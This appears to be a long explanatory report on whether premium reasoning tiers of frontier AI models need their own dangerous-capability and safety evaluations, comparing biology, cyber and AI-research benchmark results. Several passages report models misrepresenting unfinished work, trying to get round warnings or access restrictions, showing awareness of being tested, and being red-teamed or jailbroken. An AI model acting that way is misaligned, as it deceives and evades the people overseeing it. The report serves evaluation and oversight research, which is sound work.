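Epoch AI has since helped to build a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. Each system worked alone in the same harness with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. An app-only system could not take part on equal terms, because testers could not put it in the shared harness or hold it to the $300 budget.

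### Why dangerous capability tests are harder to run by hand

On FrontierMath, each evaluator could send one message and wait for one answer, but a realistic cybersecurity test may need hundreds of exchanges between the model and a computer. OpenAI built such a test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and limited each task to 300 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

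If a tester had to copy every command and result between a chat window and a test machine, one attempt at all 20 tasks could take 6,000 messages. At GPT-6 Pro's limit of 200 messages a week, that is 30 weeks. An agent product could do many of the steps itself, but the tester would have less control over its tools and environment.

Repeated attempts also matter more here, because one success can be enough to cause harm. If a system completes an attack in one attempt out of twenty, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it. A tester would need 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. For 20 tasks, that is 1,180 long runs. A tester with a large budget could script them, but four people working by hand in an app could hardly complete that many.

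Safeguards can also prevent testers from measuring what a model can do. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills with its production safeguards switched off, but the released version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. An outsider who entered the same tasks in ChatGPT would mostly get refusals, which would not show whether the model could do the work. Access to the standard API would not solve this problem.

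Refusals can be too common to treat as missing data. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry evaluations because the models refused most of the questions. The team testing Deep Think could still report a meaningful score with nine of 350 problems unanswered, but a tester missing answers to more than half the questions could not. Retrying each refusal ten times, as the team did when Deep Think gave no response, might also get the tester's account suspended.

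Grading would take longer too. The Deep Think team could still grade a badly formatted answer by comparing it with a known number. When a system writes laboratory protocols, someone with the right training has to judge whether each one would work. Hand testing is therefore better suited to short knowledge questions in biology or cybersecurity that have an answer key and that the app is willing to answer.

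## How much does the premium tier add on dangerous capability tests?

A premium reasoning tier usually adds a few percentage points to the standard model's score on the dangerous capability tests that developers have published, and sometimes adds nothing. The largest gain OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 Pro is about seven points, on a biochemistry test. A few points can still matter if the standard model is just below a safety threshold. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first Google model to reach the company's early warning mark for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached.

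### The Deep Think alert

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Each level has a lower alert threshold that shows when a model is getting close. In August 2025, the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks applied to a model that could significantly assist someone with few resources and substantially increase their ability to cause a mass casualty event.

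Google DeepMind first tested Deep Think on multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks, which cover virology, laboratory work and weapons-related knowledge. It scored higher than the company's best earlier model on all three. Experts then judged its answers to open questions. These were often more detailed than earlier models' answers and sometimes more accurate, but they did not consistently help with every critical step of an attack.

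Eight internal and seven external experts also red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from it. They worked through the stages that a poorly resourced attacker would have to complete, then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but judged that Deep Think gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages. Google cites this exercise and the model's general capabilities as its main reasons for concluding that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold.

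The alert is weak evidence about the premium mode itself. Some of the difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro may come from Deep Think's extra training. Google also added the in-depth red-teaming for Deep Think, and says its evolving methods have made it better at spotting when a model gives attackers significant help. The same 15 experts might have found something worrying in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it released the model with extra protections, including filters, usage monitoring and the power to disable accounts. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) announced that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think did not meet the critical level. Google gave no details of that analysis alongside the announcement.

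Google also changed its definition of the critical level in September 2025. The level now depends on how much additional severe harm a model could be expected to cause in the real world, with less emphasis on its capabilities in isolation. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and showed no significant change on a virology test. It is unclear which definition Google used when it cleared Deep Think, so the August alert and the November result may not be comparable.

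The most realistic evidence that Google considered in November came from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Google names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the Gemini model in that trial. Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and may be even harder than automated tests to repeat for a premium tier.

### Biology tests on OpenAI's Pro models

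OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models that reach High capability, a level in its framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Because the model was close to the threshold and parallel computation can raise some scores, the company also ran its biology tests on GPT-5 Pro.

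OpenAI presented the results in charts, and the accompanying text has no separate score for Pro. OpenAI does report that no tested model beat the 80% expert baseline on tacit laboratory knowledge, and that none matched the experts at correcting published protocols. It names the standard GPT-5 thinking model as the strongest on TroubleshootingBench, a test of errors in unpublished protocols. If these comments cover GPT-5 Pro, as they appear to, the premium setting did not improve the TroubleshootingBench score.

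OpenAI published several exact figures for GPT-5.5 Pro at the model's launch in April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) added more in June. OpenAI ran Pro with roughly ten times the standard model's test-time compute budget. The last column lists the expert score or threshold that OpenAI uses to interpret each result.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Difference in points | Comparison |
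|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | Predict structures, reaction products and the effects of mutations | 32.32% | 39.26% | +6.94 | A 30-point rise over GPT-5.4 would prompt investigation |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 44.1% | 49.58% | +5.48 | 36.4% (80th percentile expert) |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that need hands-on experience | 78.3% | 81.67% | +3.37 | 80% (expert consensus) |
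| DNA design | Design sequences that bind strongly to chosen proteins | 13.82% | 16.5% | +2.68 | 80% win rate over free software |
| Virology | Select all the likely causes and fixes for a failed experiment | 53.7% | 55.34% | +1.64 | 22.1% (median expert) |
| Protein binding | Identify the one protein in five that binds to a target | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 | 50% |
| ProtocolQA | Correct errors in published protocols | 37.3% | 36.73% | −0.57 | 54% (expert consensus) |

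The median gain is 2.7 points, for about ten times the computation. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these scores, and some of the differences are probably noise. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so Pro's lower score there amounts to a difference of less than one question.

An outside test on ordinary office work found a gain of similar size. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compares six modes of GPT-5.5 on questions about documents. Going from the lightest thinking mode to the strongest Pro mode raised accuracy by 3.98 points and made responses take about 6.8 times as long. Most of the gain came from switching to Pro. The strongest Pro mode scored 63.09%, about 3.3 points above the heaviest thinking mode, though the two scores' confidence intervals overlapped.

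Tacit knowledge is the only test in the table on which Pro passed a mark that the standard model missed. OpenAI created the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to cover all five stages of making a biological threat. They concern details that people usually learn by trying a protocol or talking to those who have. GPT-5.5 scored just below the experts' consensus score of 80%, and Pro scored just above it. OpenAI does not report how many questions there are. If there were 60, the models' scores would differ by two answers.

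The scoring method also makes this gap hard to interpret. OpenAI lists both scores as "cons@32", which normally means a majority vote over 32 attempts. The standard model therefore benefited from a large vote, and each of Pro's 32 attempts already involved parallel sampling. A user who asks each question once might see a larger gap, because the standard model would lose the vote while Pro would still sample in parallel.

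Passing the expert mark did not change OpenAI's classification of the system, because the company already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology. The same three points could have mattered a lot for a model that OpenAI was about to classify as below High.

The biochemistry result shows how testing only the standard model can miss most of a new release's gain. GPT-5.5 scored just 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, and the Pro setting added another 6.94. Pro's total lead over GPT-5.4 was therefore 8.29 points, well short of the 30 that would have prompted an investigation. OpenAI does not list a score for GPT-5.4 Pro, so Pro users may already have had a similar advantage with that model.

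One accidental experiment also suggests a sizeable gain. In early 2026, two safety researchers meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, but the AI agent handling the job ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. The researchers noticed a large improvement. On FigQA, the LAB-Bench section on interpreting scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, at 78.3%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 eight weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro came out.

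That result is hard to use because the researchers gave no matching score for GPT-5.2 Thinking and found no published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro to check it against. Reading figures is a general research skill, so a high FigQA score is only indirect evidence of danger.

### Extra computation or extra training?

The June system card lists scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on the same six tests, which makes it possible to compare the effects of computation and training. Pro is GPT-5.5 with a much larger inference budget, and Rosalind is GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. The table shows how far Pro's and Rosalind's scores were from GPT-5.5's, in percentage points.

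| Test | More computation (GPT-5.5 Pro) | More training (GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | +5.5 | +9.2 |
| Tacit knowledge | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| DNA design | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| Virology | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Protein binding | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| ProtocolQA | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The largest gain in the table, on TroubleshootingBench, came from training, without the tenfold inference budget. Results from OpenAI's other biology tests suggest that Rosalind's answers were not much longer than GPT-5.5's. On four tests of useful research skills, Rosalind used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 in three and about 3% more in the fourth.

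Extra computation helped more than specialised training in virology. OpenAI had not trained Rosalind specifically on virology or on making biological threats, and expected it to do worse than Pro on those tests. This fits the idea that extra computation can improve a model's answers across many subjects, while specialised training helps mainly in the areas it covers. But there were only six tests, and several differences were below three points, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

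GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses sophisticated biology questions, and OpenAI trained Rosalind not to. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the TroubleshootingBench questions, part of Rosalind's 9.2-point gain would reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Pro avoids most of this problem, because they are the same model with the same safety training.

Rosalind's scores also show that specialised training alone can raise a biology score by more than a premium setting does. This makes Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's results hard to interpret, because it had extra training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the later Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving at inference time, which sounds closer to OpenAI's approach. If it involves no extra training, comparing Gemini 3 models with and without Deep Think shows the effect of computation alone.

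### Why the gains almost disappear in cybersecurity

Most of these cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a simulated computer system to retrieve hidden text. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached Google's cyber alert threshold before Deep Think came out, so testing only the standard model would have produced the same warning.

Deep Think solved 73 of 76 easy challenges in Google's main set, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. Google considered this an improvement on earlier models but not a substantial one. On a second set of 48 challenges, based on skills that real attackers need, Deep Think solved 6 of 8 easy, 17 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but still had difficulty with the hardest tasks. Interim results from external testers showed abilities similar to those of earlier models.

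Google's next comparison was less favourable to the premium mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro performed considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once testers accounted for inference costs. Even at high levels of inference, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable. The model card omits the underlying scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was or how much computation Google counted as high.

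A stronger mode can be worse value for money. Suppose a standard attempt costs $1 and finds the flag 10% of the time, while a premium attempt costs $10 and finds it 40% of the time. For the price of one premium attempt, an attacker could make ten standard attempts, which would find the flag at least once 65% of the time.

This works because the attacker can tell which attempt found the flag, so a premium tier's method of choosing the best answer adds little. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols has no such check and may need weeks to try them. A good selector would be much more useful in that case, which may partly explain why OpenAI's Pro setting helps on some biology tests.

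Google's scoring also gives the standard model many chances. On its main set, Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 or 20 attempts. On the hard challenges in the skills set, both Deep Think and the Gemini 2.5 Pro models had 50 attempts. Scoring this way is like sampling the standard model many times and always picking the best answer, which leaves less for a premium mode to add. A typical user who makes one request might notice a bigger difference.

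Repeated attempts can raise scores on cyber tests substantially. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of a set of expert-level cyber tasks in a single attempt and 90.5% within five, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The margins of error were wide, at about 16 and 13 points, but the gain was still much larger than any OpenAI reports for its Pro setting in biology. Users can get most of this gain without a premium tier by rerunning the standard model.

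OpenAI has published little about GPT-5.5 Pro's performance in cybersecurity. It skipped its professional capture-the-flag challenges for Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. On CVE-Bench, which requires a model to find and exploit flaws in web applications, OpenAI reports only that both versions did slightly better than earlier models. The standard GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI lists no result for Pro, which could have passed at most one more.

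Models still have plenty of room to improve on the hardest cyber tests, but more attempts may not be enough. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a harness that could run many lines of research in parallel over several days, then set it to find flaws in widely used software, including browsers. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the search was broad enough, and the main bottleneck was judgment about which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could use. Parallel sampling mainly widens a search, so it would help less with judgment unless the system selecting among the samples had better judgment than the model.

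Whether to adjust for cost depends on what the test is for. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, presents the argument that testers should report what a system can do with a stated budget, such as $1,000 of inference, and a very good harness. On that view, releasing Deep Think might add little danger, because a skilled attacker could already spend the money on the standard model. Zvi replies that much of the difficulty is working out how to spend it well, and that a ready-made premium mode removes that work. Google's adjusted result is therefore a better guide to how much Deep Think helps a skilled attacker than to how much it helps an ordinary user.

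### Machine learning research and the next generation

Developers also test whether models could speed up AI research, since faster research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Google uses RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take a skilled engineer several hours, such as making a training program run faster. A score of 1 matches a carefully written human solution. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access, and gave each model at least 20 attempts at each of the other five.

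Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96, broadly similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did better on some tasks, especially building a language model from a restricted set of operations, and worse on others. As with the cyber tests, Google combined many attempts to estimate what a model could do in a total of 32 hours. This sampling would again reduce the advantage of a mode that does its own sampling.

On RE-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. These figures do not show how much Deep Think added, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a newer model and the model card has no RE-Bench score for it without Deep Think. Google did test both modes on cybersecurity, where the standard version of Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think added nothing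 further.

A new standard model can overtake the previous premium tier within months. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, about three and a half months after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges on what appears to be the same test of attackers' skills, compared with Deep Think's 4. It also scored higher on RE-Bench, 1.04 against 0.96. The two systems tied on tests of whether a model understands its own situation (3 of 11 challenges solved) and whether it can evade oversight (1 of 4).

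In this case, an outsider who tested only standard models would have seen the premium tier's level of cyber skill within a few months. That delay matters if the premium tier was already dangerous, but a premium tier released in August is not necessarily far ahead of the standard model released in November.

### Why some tests respond and others don't

A premium tier can add little when the standard model solves almost everything, as on FrontierMath Tier 4, or almost nothing. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving each task, ten attempts per task with a perfect selector would raise its score only to about 1%. The largest gains should come on tests where the model often produces both right and wrong answers to the same question.

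Protein binding is an example of a test at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.5 almost never identified the right protein in four attempts, and Pro never did. Picking one of the five candidates at random each time would find the right one within four attempts 59% of the time. OpenAI did not tell the model that each set contained exactly one correct protein, so it may have been naming several or none. Parallel sampling cannot correct a mistake that a model makes on every attempt.

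The tests in the middle are harder to explain. GPT-5.5 scored 32% on biochemistry and 37% on ProtocolQA, so it had room to improve on both, but the Pro setting added seven points on biochemistry and nothing on ProtocolQA. One possible reason is that a model can work out some biochemistry answers step by step and notice when an attempt contradicts itself, while ProtocolQA depends more on knowing a particular published procedure. When OpenAI ran an earlier version of these tests in 2025, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, got the highest ProtocolQA score. Looking up a missing fact may therefore help more on that test than repeated reasoning.

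TroubleshootingBench does not fit this explanation well. It also tests errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI designed it around practical knowledge that is not available online, but Pro gained more than five points on it. Perhaps the model knows enough general biology to work out some of those errors on a second or third try. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the standard model's score on each test after one attempt and after ten. If the score rose sharply on TroubleshootingBench and barely moved on ProtocolQA, the standard model's own answers would explain the difference in Pro's gains, and outside testers could predict where a premium tier would help before they had access to it.

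## Is the standard model a fair stand-in for the premium tier?

The standard model is a fair stand-in when the premium tier runs the same model and its scores are far from any safety threshold. It is a poor stand-in when the developer has given the premium tier extra training, or when a few more points could change how the developer classifies the system. It is also a better guide to rare behaviour, such as complying with a known jailbreak, than to behaviour that varies from one attempt to the next. OpenAI has mostly relied on the standard model's results for its Pro tiers, with exceptions mainly in biology. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think directly.

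### What OpenAI and Google documented

When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3 because both systems used the same underlying model.

Two months later, in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI justified this more fully by calling the standard thinking model's safety results "strong proxies" for GPT-5 Pro's. It gave this as the reason it did not repeat those tests with parallel computation. The tests covered areas such as harmful content, jailbreaks, deception, factual errors and health advice. The exception was biology, where OpenAI also tested Pro and applied the High classification with or without parallel computation.

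OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is about the Thinking version, although the company released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026. In the GPT-5.5 card a month later, OpenAI returned to the "strong proxies" rule and explained that it makes exceptions, testing Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards the system needs.

OpenAI does not repeat that rule for its next generation. The text of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention Astra Pro, and neither do the appendices OpenAI added later in September for two cheaper models and for "dots", a line of always-on agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the card, does not mention Pro either, although OpenAI announced the same day that subscribers on three plans would get it. Developers have been able to turn on pro mode for a single request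 since GPT-5.6, so OpenAI may now see it as just another way to run the model.

Google ran its full set of dangerous capability tests on a preliminary version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that differed slightly from the released one. For the upgraded Deep Think of February 2026, its evaluation document covers only general benchmarks. Google published the safety results a week later in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it focused on Deep Think mode. Anyone who read only the first document would have wrongly concluded that Google had skipped the tests. Likewise, OpenAI's silence about Astra Pro does not prove that it never tested the system.

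| Premium tier | Released | Published safety results for the premium tier itself |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | None; OpenAI pointed to the o3 card |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Full dangerous capability tests, on a preliminary version |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Biology tests |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Two outside researchers looked and found none |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | February 2026 | Dangerous capability tests, a week later in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card |
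| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | The same researchers found none |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Biology tests and some cybersecurity tests |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | None in the text of the system card or its appendices |

### The critics and their correction

Some critics objected as soon as o3-pro came out. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argued that developers call the document a system card because the model isn't the only thing that matters. If OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, he wrote, it should have said so. Zvi wanted to see o3-pro on OpenAI's charts, since its scores were presumably different from o3's. OpenAI partly addressed both complaints with the GPT-5 card. It stated which tests it had not repeated and why, and it ran the biology tests on Pro.

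The argument resumed in March 2026, when the two researchers who had accidentally run GPT-5.2 Pro on LAB-Bench wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without any public safety tests, although it was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research. They thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as its biological and chemical content filters, would also apply to it. They worried more about the precedent and about researchers misjudging what current systems could do.

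Readers then pointed the two to OpenAI's earlier explanations, which they had missed. The two added a correction saying that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that Pro was probably the standard model with software around it that uses extra computation. That removed the most alarming reading of their post, that OpenAI had released an entirely untested model.

Their main recommendation was still that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation should test such systems soon after release. They noted that OpenAI had thought GPT-5 Pro worth testing separately on biology, and that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro deserved the same testing or had already received it in private. One reader agreed that testers should measure the system, since the performance of a badly run model doesn't much matter. Another thought that only legislation would make companies publish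 the results.

### Why the standard model might be enough

One reply to the March post set out what is probably OpenAI's reasoning. A premium tier uses the same trained weights as the standard model, so it has the same knowledge and safety training, though extra computation may help it use that knowledge better. But any API customer can already run the standard model many times and build software around it, including for malicious purposes. If OpenAI has properly checked that the standard model is safe under those conditions, that check also covers Pro mode.

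This is a good argument if the two systems share a model, the safety training works the same way when the system makes several attempts, and the tests of the standard model allow for as much computation as the premium tier uses.

### Do both tiers run the same model?

The standard model is probably a fair stand-in for OpenAI's recent Pro tiers. OpenAI has said so for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and it has little reason to mislead people about it. But outsiders cannot check, and the part of the system that picks or writes the final answer might be a separately trained model. In that case, the attempts would come from the model OpenAI tested, but the answer the user sees might not.

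The app's version of a model can also differ from the API's. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat is slightly different from the one in the API and Codex, but does not explain how. The difference may be trivial, and testers who use the API model as a stand-in for a premium tier in ChatGPT have to assume it is.

Direct testing before release has a similar weakness. Google tested a preliminary version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI says differed slightly from the final one. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. If the model changes only slightly late in training, an early version of the premium tier is probably a closer match to the released tier than the finished standard model is, because the early version includes the extra computation.

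Google could not have used OpenAI's argument for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had extra training as well as parallel thinking. Some safeguards would not have carried over automatically either. For example, OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra partly with classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. A Pro mode with unchanged weights should be able to use the same classifiers, but a retrained model might need new ones.

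### Does the same training produce the same behaviour?

Each attempt in a premium tier should refuse a harmful request about as often as the standard model does. The response the user sees also depends on which attempt the system chooses.

A Pro mode that chooses among several attempts could be more or less safe than the standard model, depending on how it chooses. When OpenAI tested GPT-5's standard thinking model with known jailbreaks, the model gave a safe answer to 99.5% of prompts about non-violent crime. Suppose a Pro mode makes ten independent attempts at each prompt, and each has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. For 4.9% of prompts, at least one attempt will be unsafe (1 − 0.995^10). If the system picks an attempt at random, the user gets an unsafe answer 0.5% of the time, the same as with the standard model. If it picks the answer that looks most helpful, the rate could rise to 4.9%,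 and if it checks the attempts against OpenAI's rules, the rate could fall almost to zero.

Even in the worst of these outcomes, more than 95% of the answers would be safe. Someone determined to misuse the standard model could also send the same prompt ten times, so the premium tier would mainly save them from resending it. The standard model is therefore a reasonable guide to the premium tier's refusals, particularly if OpenAI's filters also check the final answer.

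The standard model may be a worse guide to the premium tier's honesty. OpenAI gave GPT-5 coding tasks with an obstacle it could not realistically overcome, such as missing network access, and the model misrepresented what it had done in 17% of cases. If every task carried that risk, ten attempts would include at least one false report 84% of the time. The real figure would be lower because tasks differ, but in many cases the selector would still have both honest and dishonest attempts to choose from. A selector that rewards finished work could favor a dishonest attempt that looks complete over an honest one that reports the work as unfinished, making the system less honest than the model inside it. Comparing the attempts could also expose the false report and make the system more honest. OpenAI's results for the standard model cannot show which of these happens.

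On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each response, according to OpenAI. A premium tier that merges several drafts into a longer answer could likewise make more reliable claims but give about as many answers containing a mistake.

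There is some indirect evidence that extra working time alone does not change behaviour much. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get round a warning or an access restriction in 17.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs with simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. When its search tool was unavailable, it failed to say so in 1.6% of runs at maximum effort and in 2.5% to 3.3% with the time budgets.

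Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a bigger change in how often Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, from 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting to 50.6% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning leaves more room for such remarks, so Astra may not have been any more suspicious at maximum effort. But good behaviour is less reassuring when a model seems aware of being tested. If a premium tier reasons for longer, its test results could be harder to interpret even if its behaviour looks the same.

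None of these experiments used a Pro mode. OpenAI could check directly by running a few of its behaviour tests in both standard and Pro modes, without repeating them all. It did something similar for dots, its always-on agents, repeating many of its alignment tests with the agents' own software and time settings but relying on Astra's existing results for dangerous capabilities. With GPT-5 Pro it did the reverse, keeping the standard model's behaviour results and repeating the biology tests. Both choices are sensible if persistence mainly affects how a system behaves and parallel sampling mainly affects what it can do, but there is still little evidence for that assumption.

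### Do the tests allow for the extra computation?

In cybersecurity, the standard model is mostly a fair stand-in for the premium tier. OpenAI ran GPT-5 16 times on each of its capture-the-flag challenges and scored it on whether it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. A Pro mode that picks from up to 12 attempts at the same effort could not score higher than that.

OpenAI went much further with GPT-6 Astra. Its experts gave the model the source code for a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The model ran on the ultra setting with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI also had it attack the core of an operating system, which took less than 12 hours. A subscriber who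 sends one request to Astra Pro is unlikely to get nearly that much computation.

The biology tests leave more room for scores to rise. OpenAI uses four of them to judge whether a model has reached High capability, and all but the tacit knowledge test score the model on a single attempt. Parallel sampling could raise those single-attempt scores, which helps explain why OpenAI chose biology for its separate tests of Pro.

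OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that longer runs or different software around the model could reveal abilities that its tests missed. Pro mode provides extra computation and different software. OpenAI repeats this standard warning from card to card, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the standard model's score as enough for every premium tier.

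GPT-5's results show that the warning is justified. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the standard thinking model solved none of five scenarios without hints, despite 30 attempts at each. The smaller "mini" version solved one of them twice. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model typically worked for a shorter time. If so, a setting that made it work longer might have changed the result. The difference was still only two successes in 150 attempts, so it was no sign of a dangerous capability.

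A model trained not to refuse can score lower than the ordinary version. SecureBio tested GPT-5 and a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. The helpful-only version scored 42.9% on questions about human pathogens, against 53.7% for the ordinary one, and 37.7% against 41.4% on a virology test. The extra training may have damaged some of the model's skills, though the two versions were also from different dates. Testers therefore need to try several versions and settings to estimate the most a model can do, and the premium tier is an obvious one to include.

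### When a few points could matter

The clearest published case of a difference between the tiers is the tacit knowledge test, where GPT-5.5 Pro passed the experts' mark and the standard model did not. OpenAI later said the test has 60 questions, so the mark is 48 correct answers. GPT-5.5 got 47 and Pro got 49.

How testers count refusals can matter much more than which tier they use. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on the same test, well below the mark. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating the model, and the score rose to 90%. That added 16 questions to the score, while Pro added two to GPT-5.5's. An outside tester who used Astra Pro but counted refusals as failures could get a much lower score than one who used standard Astra and counted them as correct.

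A score below the threshold is more reassuring when the margin is larger than any plausible gain from the premium tier. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored 45.37% after the adjustment for refusals, 8.6 points below the threshold of 54%. That gap is larger than any gain OpenAI has reported for GPT-5.5 Pro. The result makes no practical difference for Astra, because OpenAI already treats it as High in biology, but a tester could apply the same reasoning to a model whose classification was still open.

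By September 2026, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Testing Pro could not raise that classification, but it could still show how much more an attacker might achieve. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges but none of the seven in the hardest group.

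In biology, the question is whether Pro could bring Astra closer to Critical. OpenAI uses four tests for Critical, and the standard model missed the threshold on all of them. It came closest when predicting how well modified versions of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would assemble and package their genetic material. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts every variant in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. Astra scored 0.528, and the threshold is 0.600.

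Parallel sampling could help on a test like this, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. Suppose each attempt's predictions have a correlation of r with the truth and ρ with those of any other attempt. For ordinary correlations, and approximately for rank correlations, the average of k attempts then scores:

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With r = 0.528 and eight attempts, the score would be about 0.61 if ρ were 0.7 and 0.58 if ρ were 0.8. Whether Pro could pass the threshold would therefore depend on how much its attempts differed and whether it averaged them.

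There are reasons to doubt that it would pass. All the attempts would learn from the same 5,000 examples, so they might make nearly the same predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol also scored within 0.006 of Astra, so something other than model strength may be holding the score down. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and considers several tests together, and Astra fell further short on the other three. A slightly better score on this one would probably not make the system Critical.

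The result for AI research is harder to judge. Astra is still below the High level for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI has not applied the extra safeguards that High would require in that area. In one test, the model had to fix 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Astra fixed 32 (78.05%), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold for High without giving the threshold in the accompanying text. Fixing one more bug would add 2.4 points, close to the median gain from Pro in biology. If Astra is near the threshold, OpenAI's reason for testing GPT-5 Pro on biology would also apply to testing Astra Pro on AI research.

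## What do agent products add that a bare model lacks?

Agent products add tools, ways to manage memory and often extra training. On the dangerous capability tests that developers have published, web browsing adds only a few points when the system can't look up the answers. It helps more when a question depends on obscure publications. Memory can matter much more on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with a simple harness and 99.9% with one that kept the model's earlier reasoning. Any tester can use the API to turn on the settings behind the second score.

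### What a tester can rebuild

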